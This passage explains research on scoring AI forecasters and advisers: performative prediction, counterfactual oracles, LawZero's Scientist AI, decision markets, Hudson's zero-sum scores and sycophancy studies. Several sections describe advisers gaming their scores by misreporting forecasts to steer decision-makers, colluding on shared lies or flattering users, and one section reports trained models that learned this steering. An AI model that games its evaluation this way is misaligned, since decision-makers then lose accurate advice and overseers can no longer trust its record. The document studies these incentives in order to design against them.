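Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people change their choices because an AI has supposedly predicted them. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

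In one study of 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15.3 per cent when a random device filled the box. Nobody had told the participants that the AI was accurate, and it made no real predictions.

Another study had 201 participants choose five times and showed them the prediction and the result after each round. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for one group and "both" for the other. The overall accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because members of the second group increasingly took both boxes.

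Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning could explain much of it, since Box B was always empty for the second group and anyone who took it alone earned nothing. But many real predictions also change what people can gain. If a bank refuses someone credit because it expects them to default, their finances may get worse. In either case, an evaluator who saw only the accuracy figures would think the AI had improved.

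The council could look for such effects by showing forecasts to some households and not to others. But a small trial can mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample make the forecasts come true while the wider population makes them wrong.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

An adviser can't gain from influencing readers if the evaluator scores it only when it has none. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an AI that does nothing but answer questions:

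1. The AI writes its forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to hide the forecast from everyone.
3. If the forecast is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the AI using a proper score.
4. If it is not, the AI receives no reward, and people read the forecast after the AI has shut down.

The AI is rewarded only when its forecast could not have changed the outcome, so it does best by reporting the true probability for a world where nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram with no path from the world where people read the forecast to the AI's reward.

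This suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says people generally want warnings to be self-defeating. If intensive-care staff give no extra care when they have no forecast, the AI will report a 90 per cent chance of death. The staff will read that, give the extra care and cut the chance to 20 per cent.

But the result depends on what people do without a forecast. If the ward gives extra care by default, the AI will report 20 per cent. The ward will then withhold the care and 90 per cent of the patients will die. Anyone reading such a forecast has to know which default it assumes.

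Hiding forecasts also harms patients directly. If the ward gives no extra care when a forecast is hidden, and hides one forecast in 100, then 100 of every 10,000 such patients go without extra care, and about 70 more die than if the ward had read every forecast. The AI also learns slowly, because it must make 100,000 forecasts to get 1,000 scored ones. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides forecasts only inside the AI's model of the world. This variant withholds no real forecasts, but its answers depend on that model.

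Forecasts that people read can also be wrong by a wide margin. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became the sum of 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been and 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the network learns to forecast 6, and publication raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-confirming.

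The method also requires an automatic scorer that the AI can't manipulate. If the council hides one AI's forecast, it must not ask another AI the same question and read its answer, because the second AI would then influence the world that the hidden forecast is about.

### Rewarding stability

Another approach lets people read the forecasts but stops the adviser from improving its score through their reactions. A forecast is performatively stable if, holding fixed the outcomes it produces, no other forecast would score better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper score, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is self-confirming.

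An evaluator can often reach a stable forecast by having the adviser repeatedly publish a forecast, observe how often the event follows, and use that frequency as its next forecast. In the petrol example, an adviser that starts at 50 per cent moves to 26, then 21.2, then 20.2. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that prediction markets come close to self-confirming forecasts if each trader has little weight.

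When more than one forecast would confirm itself, the starting point determines which one the adviser reaches. The newspaper's AI settles at 10 per cent if it starts below 60, and at 90 per cent if it starts above. The town may therefore have a bank run by accident, even though the AI didn't steer towards one to improve its score. In the ward, the procedure never settles, because a forecast of 90 per cent mortality leads to 20 per cent mortality, and a forecast of 20 per cent leads to 90.

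### Training in which consequences never feed back

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to keep a model from acquiring any stake in the effects of its forecasts. Their proposal, called Scientist AI, comes from the nonprofit LawZero and works as follows:

1. Developers label the training data to separate facts from claims. "An engineer wrote that the levee is sound" goes in as a fact about what the engineer wrote, and the predictor has to work out how likely it is that the levee is sound.
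2. They train the predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed dataset.
3. They never reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its published answers cause. They may add those results to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations.
4. Separate code, with criteria that people can inspect, decides which answers to publish.

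The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts, because the code can query it about what would happen if a given number were published. The code then looks for a self-confirming forecast. If there are several, it chooses one by a stated criterion, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can publish the forecast with the smallest gap between the published number and the prediction given its publication. A guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far above what it would be if the code published nothing.

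In the intensive-care ward, the smallest gap is at 70 per cent, a forecast that leads the ward to withhold care. If the ward also withholds care when it has no forecast, the guardrail will not block this one, because publishing it causes no more deaths than publishing nothing. To get a better result, someone must give the code a criterion that counts the deaths it could prevent. Bengio and colleagues say that people must define the harms, and they accept that this is very difficult.

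Their safety argument concerns predictors that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They group predictors by how far their answers are from the target and prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply a group's share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short, and the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are really small.

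Bengio and colleagues suggest that *R* is tiny by imagining a harmful chatbot that succeeds only if the guardrail misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1 per cent chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors can have a common cause, so a predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless could make thousands of these mistakes at once. Tests could show that *R* is too large, but not that it is small enough.

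The case for a small *C* is that training contains no signal towards harmful consequences. One objection is that a capable model might develop its own goals anyway. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a model would either reveal those goals in the explanations the system must give or have to keep up a rare pattern of coordinated errors. They concede that the model could hold beliefs it never puts into words, and that they have only partly solved this problem.

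Their formal definition of consequence-invariance also permits some steering. It requires the predictor to treat futures alike if they share a past and the starting assumptions don't distinguish between them. In one of their examples, forecasts nudge a number up or down from zero. The definition rules out steering the number towards 10 from both sides, because that would favour 10 over −10, but it allows steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The Brier score has a similar weakness, since it is neutral between the bank's survival and failure but still rewards making either nearly certain.

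The argument also assumes that the data and starting assumptions are neutral and that the ideal predictor is itself safe behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling of facts and claims must achieve but do not give a finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to act. An outside critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, expresses doubt that the method would work and argues that, if it did, it would have the same alignment failures as AI that pursues goals.

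Feedback could also return after training if customers renew their contracts with whichever predictor has the best record. They would then be selecting for forecasts that make the world more predictable, even if no single training run rewarded that. The ban on choosing between versions by their effects would have to cover customers too.

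## Scoring conditional forecasts that are used to choose an action

In the intensive-care ward, no forecast of a patient's chance of dying could be correct, because the forecast decided who got extra care. Suppose the staff instead ask how likely the patient is to die with the extra care and how likely without it. The correct answers are 20 and 90 per cent, whatever the adviser says. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts always have a correct answer if the forecast can affect the outcome only by changing the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome.

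The council can use conditional forecasts in the same way:

1. List the actions it might take.
2. Ask the adviser for a forecast of the outcome under each action.
3. Take the action whose forecast it likes best.
4. Wait for the outcome, and score only the forecast for that action.

The council compares predicted outcomes without writing down a utility function, but the listed actions have to be specific. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. An adviser could still influence what the diner orders, for instance by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal, so that they choose something cheap.

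### Lying about the action nobody will take

Suppose the council can protect the town with either a barrier or sandbags. The barrier has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the town dry and the sandbags have a 25 per cent chance. These probabilities come from an example by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm, who first analysed this procedure's incentives in 2010.

| Forecast chance of staying dry | Council uses | True chance of staying dry | Expected logarithmic score | Expected Brier score |
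|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 50%, sandbags 25% (honest) | Barrier | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Barrier 20%, sandbags 25% | Sandbags | 25% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Both scores are penalties, so the adviser does better by understating how well the barrier would work, although this halves the town's chance of staying dry. The council would see nothing wrong in the adviser's record, because the forecast for the sandbags is accurate and nobody finds out what would have happened with the barrier.

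Hudson shows that the adviser in the ward example scores best by forecasting 90 per cent mortality without the extra care and an even higher rate with it. The staff then withhold the care, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for honest forecasts.

### Why no value-neutral score prevents this

Othman and Sandholm proved that no value-neutral score solves this problem when the evaluator has one adviser and always takes the action with the best forecast. Such a score cannot both make honesty about the chosen action the adviser's best strategy and guarantee that the evaluator chooses the action it would prefer if it knew the truth.

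The convex curve *G* from the section on proper scores shows why. If the sign is flipped so that higher scores are better, an honest adviser's expected score is *G*(*p*) when the council takes an action that keeps the town dry with probability *p*. The adviser therefore prefers the action with the highest *G*(*p*), while the council prefers the one with the highest *p*. A value-neutral score treats "dry" and "flooded" alike, so *G*(0.25) equals *G*(0.75), for example. A strictly convex curve with this symmetry is lowest at 0.5. The adviser would rather be scored on the sandbags than on the barrier, and it can arrange this without losing any score by understating the barrier's chance of keeping the town dry.

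A score can avoid the problem if it specifies which outcome is good. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a score that gives the adviser 2*p* − *p*² if the town stays dry and −*p*² if it floods. An honest adviser's expected score is *p*², which is 0.25 for the barrier and 0.06 for the sandbags, so the barrier is the better choice for both the adviser and the council. With two outcomes, the council only has to state which one it prefers, but with more, the equivalent score needs a utility for each outcome, which ties the reward to the evaluator's utility.

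Even this score fails in a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders take turns revising a shared forecast for each action, and each trader is paid for how much they improve the forecast for the action the decision-maker takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3.

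If this trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, because the trader hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for having corrected the solar forecast. Othman and Sandholm showed that every score leaves opportunities to profit from misleading forecasts like this one when the decision-maker always follows the best forecast.

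### Choosing at random

The adviser could lie safely about the barrier because it knew that the council wouldn't use it. Chen and Kash proved that some score makes honesty about every action strictly best if the council chooses at random and gives every action some chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give a simple version that also works for markets in which each trader considers one forecast at a time. After reading the forecasts, the council gives each action *a* a probability *d*ₐ, draws an action, and divides the usual score by that action's probability:

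score = *s*(*p*ₐ, *o*) / *d*ₐ.

The adviser's expected score is the sum, over all actions, of the probability *d*ₐ of taking each action times the expected score for that action. The *d*ₐ cancels, so the adviser expects the same total as if the council could try every action and score every forecast.

Suppose the council chooses the option with the better forecast 99 per cent of the time and the other option 1 per cent. An honest adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, whichever option has the better forecast. Understating the barrier's probability as 20 per cent instead of 50 per cent now adds a penalty of (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 to that score.

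Chen and colleagues also prove that in such a market, reporting honestly about every action can be a trader's strictly best choice only if every action has some chance of being chosen. If the council will never use the barrier, two traders who disagree only about the barrier expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can make each strictly prefer their own honest report.

This requirement makes the method expensive if the council pays advisers in money. When the council draws the 1 per cent option, it multiplies the score by 100, and the most it could lose grows without limit as the smallest probability shrinks. To find the lowest probability that a budget allows, Chen and colleagues divide the largest payment any action could require before this multiplication by the budget. If that payment is £1,000 and the budget is £20,000, every action needs a probability of at least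 5 per cent. With ten possible actions, the council would then take something other than its favourite at least 45 per cent of the time.

Some actions are unacceptable at any probability. If the choice is between evacuating and staying, the council would occasionally have to leave people at home when it expected a flood. Chen and colleagues concede that a commitment to follow the random draw is not credible. In their example, a project manager would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, though managers prefer the faster one. An adviser who expects the evaluator to ignore an unwelcome draw again has a reason to lie.

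Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that rare actions provide little training data.

Randomising without the right weights can make a market less informative. In an example from Chen and Kash, the decision-maker picks between two actions with probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success. The market's forecasts start at 80 and 70 per cent, which are correct, but the next trader gains slightly by changing both to 75, and no later trader with the same beliefs has a reason to change them back.

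The method is more practical where random choices do little harm, as in a simulation. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used such scores to train simulated agents that pool their information to choose actions.

### Scoring two advisers against each other

Hudson's solution uses a second adviser instead of random choice. All the advisers give forecasts for every action, and the council scores each one relative to the others on the action it takes:

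score of adviser *i* = *s*(*p*ᵢₐ, *o*) − average of *s*(*p*ⱼₐ, *o*) over the other advisers *j*.

Here *s* is any value-neutral, strictly proper score, and *p*ᵢₐ is adviser *i*'s forecast for the action *a*. The advisers' scores always add up to zero, so one adviser's score can rise only if another's falls.

With the Brier score and two advisers, let *q* be the true probability of the outcome under the chosen action. Each adviser's expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) plus its squared error. The subtraction removes *q*(1 − *q*), and adviser 1's expected score is

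(*p*₁ − *q*)² − (*p*₂ − *q*)².

Steering the council towards a more predictable action would lower *q*(1 − *q*) for both advisers, so neither gains an advantage from it.

The two advisers might still tell the same lie. To prevent this, the council considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson calls this the optimistic rule. Under it, either adviser can do better by abandoning a shared lie.

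| What both advisers say | Council uses | How one adviser can gain | That adviser's new expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 20%, sandbags 25% | Sandbags | Say 50% for the barrier, so that the council uses it | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 |
| Barrier 50%, sandbags 60% | Sandbags | Say 25% for sandbags, which the council still uses because of the other's 60% | 0 − 0.12 = −0.12 |
| Barrier 50%, sandbags 25% (honest) | Barrier | No change helps | 0 |

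The general proof follows the same steps. In equilibrium, every adviser must expect a score of zero. But if the advisers oversell a bad action or undersell the best one, at least one of them could expect a positive score by reporting honestly, so the advisers can't be in equilibrium. Hudson concludes that with two or more advisers, honesty is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the evaluator takes its preferred action and receives honest forecasts for it.

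Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong, within limits. If one adviser's forecast for the sandbags is bad enough, the other can overstate their chance of success just enough that the council uses them, and still be more accurate than the first. Both advisers could give sandbags a zero chance of success without creating such an opportunity under the Brier score, but not under the logarithmic score, which gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the sandbags work.

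An evaluator may find it hard to ignore the less favourable forecasts. With two advisers, it can average their forecasts instead, provided that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes its preference between them. With three or more advisers, one honest adviser may be unable to shift the average far enough. The proof then requires either that groups of advisers can act together or that the evaluator occasionally leaves one adviser out at random.

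Hudson also proves that any value-neutral score that gives these incentives whatever the evaluator's preferences must have the zero-sum form above, apart from an added term that depends only on the other advisers' forecasts. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

The council can handle a long list of evacuation plans by splitting it in half, asking for forecasts for each half, keeping the better half and repeating. With 1,024 plans, this takes ten comparisons. If the council also wants honest forecasts for actions it probably won't take, it can choose each of those it could accept with a small probability. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires it to risk a disastrous action.

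### Testing the zero-sum score

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities. A simulated evaluator had a random utility function and usually chose actions with high expected utility. The scores were calculated without that function.

Hudson then trained models to predict the outcomes. To create a strong incentive to steer the evaluator's choice, the training updated each model based on how its forecasts affected that choice, as well as on their accuracy. One group trained with an ordinary logarithmic score, and another with the zero-sum score against identical copies. In a third group, the zero-sum score compared two different forecasts from the same model, produced by randomly switching off parts of its network.

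The ordinary models became the most accurate about the actions the evaluator took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the evaluator's utility stopped improving. With either zero-sum method, accuracy and utility both kept rising. An evaluator that looked only at the forecasts it could score would have picked the ordinary models, even though they were manipulating it.

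A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the incentive to steer. Competition between two different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further, and gave the evaluator higher utility. The results changed little when Hudson switched to the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or used more than two advisers. The models were very small and the world was invented, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, especially with real data.

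### Unequal knowledge and collusion

Hudson's proofs assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities. An adviser that knows more than another can again have a reason to steer the decision. Suppose a crack leaves the barrier with only a 10 per cent chance of keeping the town dry. Adviser 1 knows this, but adviser 2 says 35 per cent. Both correctly give sandbags a 25 per cent chance, and the council averages their forecasts.

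If adviser 1 is honest, the average forecast for the barrier is 22.5 per cent, the council uses sandbags, and both advisers score zero. If adviser 1 says 16 per cent instead, the average rises to 25.5 per cent and the council uses the barrier. Adviser 1's expected score is then 0.06² − 0.25² = −0.06, which is better than zero. Adviser 1 benefits from adviser 2's ignorance only if the council wrongly chooses the barrier. Under the optimistic rule, the council would rely on the 35 per cent forecast and use the barrier whatever adviser 1 said.

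Hudson is less concerned about this when both advisers are parts of the same model, and notes that the advisers stayed honest in the experiments even when their forecasts differed. But those differences came from random changes to one network, which is a weaker test than giving one adviser important information that the other lacks.

Two advisers can't both improve their scores by colluding, since the scores add up to zero. But the theory assumes that advisers care only about their scores. If two copies of a model both favour sandbags for some other reason, they can tell the same lie and each score zero, the same score they would get by both being honest. Either could raise its score by exposing the lie, but this protects the council only if one of them would do it.

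### Scoring one adviser over many similar cases

Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts can fail in more ways than Othman and Sandholm considered, because people don't always take the action with the best forecast. Suppose people take the less predictable action whenever the adviser's forecasts are close to correct. The adviser may then score best by misreporting even for the action people take. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper score works for every way people might respond.

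They offer two remedies. In one, the adviser's reward is the evaluator's utility plus a proper score, scaled so that the score can never outweigh the difference in expected utility between two actions. The evaluator must therefore know its utilities and the smallest such difference.

The other remedy needs no utilities, only groups of similar cases. It extends their method for performative forecasts, which scores the gap between a forecast and the probability that results from it. Suppose *n* similar towns use the barrier after receiving the same forecasts, and a share *f* of them stay dry. If the adviser's forecast for the barrier was *p*, its penalty is

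(*p* − *f*)² − *f*(1 − *f*)/(*n* − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in the outcomes, so the expected penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. If 10 of 20 towns stay dry, an adviser who said 50 per cent gets a penalty of −0.01, and one who said 20 per cent gets 0.08. The council applies the same formula to every action that at least two towns took and averages the results over all the towns.

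As before, the adviser gains nothing by making outcomes more predictable, but it also isn't penalised for steering towns towards a predictable action. If it understates how well the barrier works and every town uses sandbags, its expected penalty is still zero. The score removes the adviser's motive for this lie but, unlike Hudson's method, doesn't reward a rival for exposing it. Honesty would score strictly better than lying only if some towns used each option.

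### Judging who knows more from decisions alone

Sometimes nobody gives a forecast. For example, a government acts, the opposition says what it would have done, and the public sees only the result of the government's choice. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an observer can eventually tell which of the two parties is better informed. In this setting, one party knows everything the other knows, plus something that would improve its decisions, and each cares only about being judged better informed.

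If both parties chose what they thought best, the public might not be able to tell from the record which one knew more. Suppose the choice is always between a safe project and a risky one. In a third of cases both parties choose the safe project. In another third both choose the risky one, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In the rest, the government chooses the safe project and the opposition recommends the risky one. Those risky projects might have succeeded 80 per cent of the time if the opposition is better informed, but only 40 per cent if the government is. The public's record is the same in both cases because nobody tried those projects.

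Babichenko mainly studies scoring tests, which score each decision using the two choices and the observed result, then average the scores. When both parties choose at the same time, one such test always identifies the better-informed party in the long run. In this test, if the result is worth *u* and there are *n* possible actions, the government gains *u* when the choices match and loses *u*/(*n* − 1) when they differ. The government therefore tries to match the opposition, which tries to avoid a match. Playing well requires knowing how much each action is worth, so the better-informed party can win.

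This test's score includes how good the result was, so the test is not value-neutral. It also leads to bad decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one action is worth 9 and the other 1. If the government always took the better action, the opposition could always choose the other and win. In equilibrium, the government takes the better action only 10 per cent of the time, and the public gets an average of 1.8 instead of 9.

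Other scoring tests can do better, but only to a limited extent. With two actions, choosing by coin toss already guarantees the public half of the welfare that the decision-maker could have achieved. Babichenko proves that, in this case, no scoring test can both guarantee more than half and identify the better-informed party.

If one party sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test works in general. There is an exception when one action is safe, the other is risky, and the adviser speaks first. A better-informed decision-maker can then take the risk whenever it knows the adviser's caution is mistaken, and the result will show who was right. If the decision-maker goes first and chooses the safe action, the adviser may know that the risk was worth taking but can't prove it.

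These limits depend on giving every decision equal weight. For simultaneous choices, an observer could run the test only on decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on (100 of the first 10,000) and give the decision-maker a small reward for good results on all the others. In the long run, this identifies the better-informed party with a probability as close to 1 as the observer likes, with almost no loss of welfare.

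The limits also disappear if the parties provide more information. Babichenko suggests asking both parties to forecast the result of the action the decision-maker takes, and choosing the party whose forecasts have the smaller average squared error. An adviser who doesn't yet know which action that will be can give a forecast for each possible action.

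## Rewarding recommendations by how well they turn out

If the council doesn't want to compare forecasts for a dozen plans, it could ask the adviser for one recommendation and a forecast of what will happen if the council follows it. The council would pay the adviser after seeing the outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments make honesty the adviser's best strategy.

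The Brier score is a bad choice. Flip its sign so that higher is better, and extend it to several outcomes. An adviser that gave probability *p*(*o*) to the outcome that occurred then earns

2*p*(*o*) − Σ *p*²,

where the sum covers all the possible outcomes. Suppose the best plan leads to one of *m* outcomes with equal probability, and another plan leads to a single bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast for the best plan earns 2/*m* − *m* × 1/*m*² = 1/*m*, while an honest forecast for the bad plan earns 2 − 1 = 1. If the best plan could end in four ways, the adviser expects 0.25 for recommending it and 1 for recommending a plan that is sure to flood the town. Its forecast is accurate either way.

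### What a payment can make an adviser reveal

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment never favours a worse recommendation, it can strictly reward the adviser for honestly reporting the expected utility of the recommended action but, except in some degenerate cases, nothing else about the outcome. For example, it can't strictly reward honest reports of the variance, or of the probability that the water traps someone.

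To see why, suppose two plans both have an expected utility of 0.5. Sandbags always give a result worth 0.5, while a barrier gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. If an honest adviser expected more pay for recommending sandbags, it would still expect more for a slightly worse sandbag plan, worth 0.49, and would recommend that plan over the better barrier. Honest advisers must therefore expect the same pay for any two plans with the same expected utility.

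Suppose the adviser recommends the barrier with a false forecast that has the right expected utility, 0.5. Honest forecasts earn the same expected pay for every plan worth 0.5, and the false forecast can't earn more than that for any of these plans. It earns exactly that much for the plan that it would describe correctly. The expected pay for a fixed forecast is an average of the payments for each outcome, weighted by the true probabilities, so it changes in a straight line as those probabilities change. A straight line that reaches its maximum partway along, rather than only at an end, must be flat. The false forecast therefore earns as much as the truth, provided that it gives some probability to everything that could happen.

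The same reasoning determines the form of the payment. For any given report, changing the outcome probabilities without changing the expected utility must leave the expected pay unchanged. That is possible only if

payment = *a* × (utility obtained) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* can depend on the report. The number *a* can't be negative, because the adviser would then do best by recommending the worst plan.

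When there are only two possible outcomes, the council loses no information under this restriction, because the expected utility determines their probabilities. When there are more than two, the council can still get an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected utility, but it has no guarantee of getting honest probabilities for the individual outcomes.

### Selling the adviser shares

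Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret *a* as a number of shares in the council's project, each worth the utility the council obtains. An adviser with a fixed number of shares wants the project to go well, so it recommends the best plan, but it has no reason to report the expected utility accurately. The council can give it a reason by selling it shares at a rising price.

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the adviser can buy fractions of a share. The price per share starts at zero and equals the number already bought, so *r* shares cost *r*²/2 in total. If the council obtains utility *y*, the adviser's payment is

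*s* = *r* × *y* − *r*²/2.

The adviser keeps buying until the price reaches what it expects a share to pay. The number of shares it buys, *r*, is therefore its report of the expected utility. If the true expected utility is μ, its expected payment is

*r*μ − *r*²/2 = μ²/2 − (*r* − μ)²/2,

which is highest when *r* equals μ. The table assumes that a barrier has an expected utility of 0.8 and sandbags 0.5.

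| Recommendation | Reported expected utility | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 0.8 (honest) | 0.32 |
| Barrier | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Sandbags | 0.5 (honest) | 0.125 |
| Sandbags | 0.8 | 0.08 |

If staying dry is worth 1 and flooding is worth 0, this reward is half the previous section's score with a dry town as the good outcome.

The rule gives an adviser little incentive to recommend the better plan when every option is poor. The adviser gains 0.075 by recommending a plan worth 0.8 instead of one worth 0.7, but only 0.015 by recommending a plan worth 0.2 instead of one worth 0.1. The council can correct this by giving the adviser one free share at the start, which adds 0.1 to both gains.

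The council learns less from other price schedules. If it gives the adviser one share and offers a second for 0.6, it learns only whether the adviser expects the plan to be worth more than 0.6.

The council can still use ordinary proper scores for anything its decision can't affect. Suppose it will read an upstream gauge on Friday before it acts. The adviser can forecast the reading and be graded with a Brier score, recommend an action for each possible reading, and buy separate shares that pay only if a particular reading occurs.

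With several advisers, the same theorems rule out some familiar market features, at least when any adviser might know something that overturns the others' advice. No adviser may bet against the project, because it would then profit from bad advice. The council also can't pay advisers according to how far they change its mind, as a prediction market does. Under a strict rule, even an adviser whose information turns out to be useless expects some pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing each adviser's pay on how much the council would have paid beforehand for that adviser's information.

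### Giving the outcome a mark

To use these payments, the council only has to score the one outcome that occurred, which it can do on Monday. The adviser has the harder job of predicting the score the council would give each possible outcome.

The marks have to reflect how much better one outcome is than another, because the adviser will maximise their average. On a scale of 0 to 10, the utilities from the opening example become 10 for a dry weekend at home, 9 for an evacuation and 0 for a flood with people at home. With those marks, the adviser switches from staying to evacuating when the chance of a flood reaches 10 per cent, which is the council's own threshold. If councillors are unwilling to give any weekend less than 5, and so give the flood a 5, staying has an expected mark of 10 − 5*p*, and the adviser recommends it until the chance of a flood reaches 20 per cent. A ranking of the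 three outcomes would not reveal this error, because both sets of marks put them in the same order.

The council can sometimes score advice it rejected. Della Penna describes a payment equal to the value the recommended action would have had, given what happened. The river's height doesn't depend on whether the town evacuates, so a council that decided against evacuating can work out what evacuating would have been worth. But to do so it needs a value for each combination of action and river height, including combinations that never occurred.

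### Rating one outcome or choosing among forecasts

Hudson's zero-sum scores, which reward each of two advisers for forecasting better than the other, never require the council to rate an outcome. Hudson and Oesterheld have debated whether this is an advantage.

Oesterheld proposed dividing the work between two advisers. One recommends an action and is rewarded in proportion to the utility of the result. The other forecasts the outcome of following that recommendation and is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. Both have a reason to be honest even if they know different things, whereas Hudson's proofs assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities.

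Hudson objected that rewarding the first adviser requires the evaluator to specify a utility function, and that anyone who could do that properly could skip the forecasts and train an AI to maximise the function directly. Oesterheld replied that the evaluator needs to assess only the outcome that occurs, whereas Hudson's method requires it to compare whole probability distributions over outcomes, which are enormous in realistic cases. A forecast for one evacuation plan might cover thousands of combinations of road accidents, stranded patients and lost trade.

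The two also disagree about which method is easier to abuse. Hudson considers it much safer for people to choose an action knowing its predicted consequences than for an AI to choose by maximizing a specified utility function. An AI that maximizes such a function may find a plan that is terrible in some way the function omits, whereas people choosing among forecasts aren't pushing towards any extreme. Hudson adds the condition that the forecasts must reveal what the AI knows.

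Oesterheld answered that an evaluator who rates outcomes can still choose the plan. The council could read forecasts for every plan, choose one, and pay the adviser a share of the result. Oesterheld's own worry is that asking people to judge forecasts gives advisers more reason to deceive them by finding plans whose forecasts look good. Large forecasts leave room to hide bad consequences, and people misjudge risk in ways an adviser can exploit. On this view, people judge a single outcome much more reliably than forecasts.

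Zero-sum scoring removes most of an adviser's reason to favour a particular plan, but an adviser who receives a share of the result gains whenever the council gives a high mark. That adviser therefore has a reason to influence how the council sees the facts on Monday, even though Oesterheld is probably right that those facts are easier to judge than Thursday's forecasts.

Oesterheld accepts that Hudson's method has one clear advantage, though perhaps not an important one: it works even when the evaluator isn't trying to maximize an average. Suppose the council refuses any plan with more than a one in 1,000 chance of mass deaths, however good the plan is otherwise. Under Hudson's method, the council can apply that rule when choosing among forecasts. An adviser paid by shares would recommend the plan with the highest expected mark, even if it breaks the rule.

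### People give flattery high marks

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbots more and often described them as "objective" or "fair".

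The flattery made people's judgment worse. After the live chats, those whose chatbot had taken their side were about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. An adviser rewarded according to these ratings would do best by giving the more harmful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an unmodified model with versions told to be objective or flattering. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right one 82 per cent of the time, the unmodified model 60 per cent and the most flattering version 9 per cent. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the unmodified model. In another study,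 people who used the different versions to improve their emails produced writing of similar quality.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, and their instructions changed the model's tone along with its willingness to agree. People may therefore have disliked bluntness more than disagreement. Cheng and colleagues separated tone from agreement in one experiment by writing flattering and unflattering replies in both a warm and a neutral style. The warm style had no significant effect on quality ratings, but taking the participant's side did.

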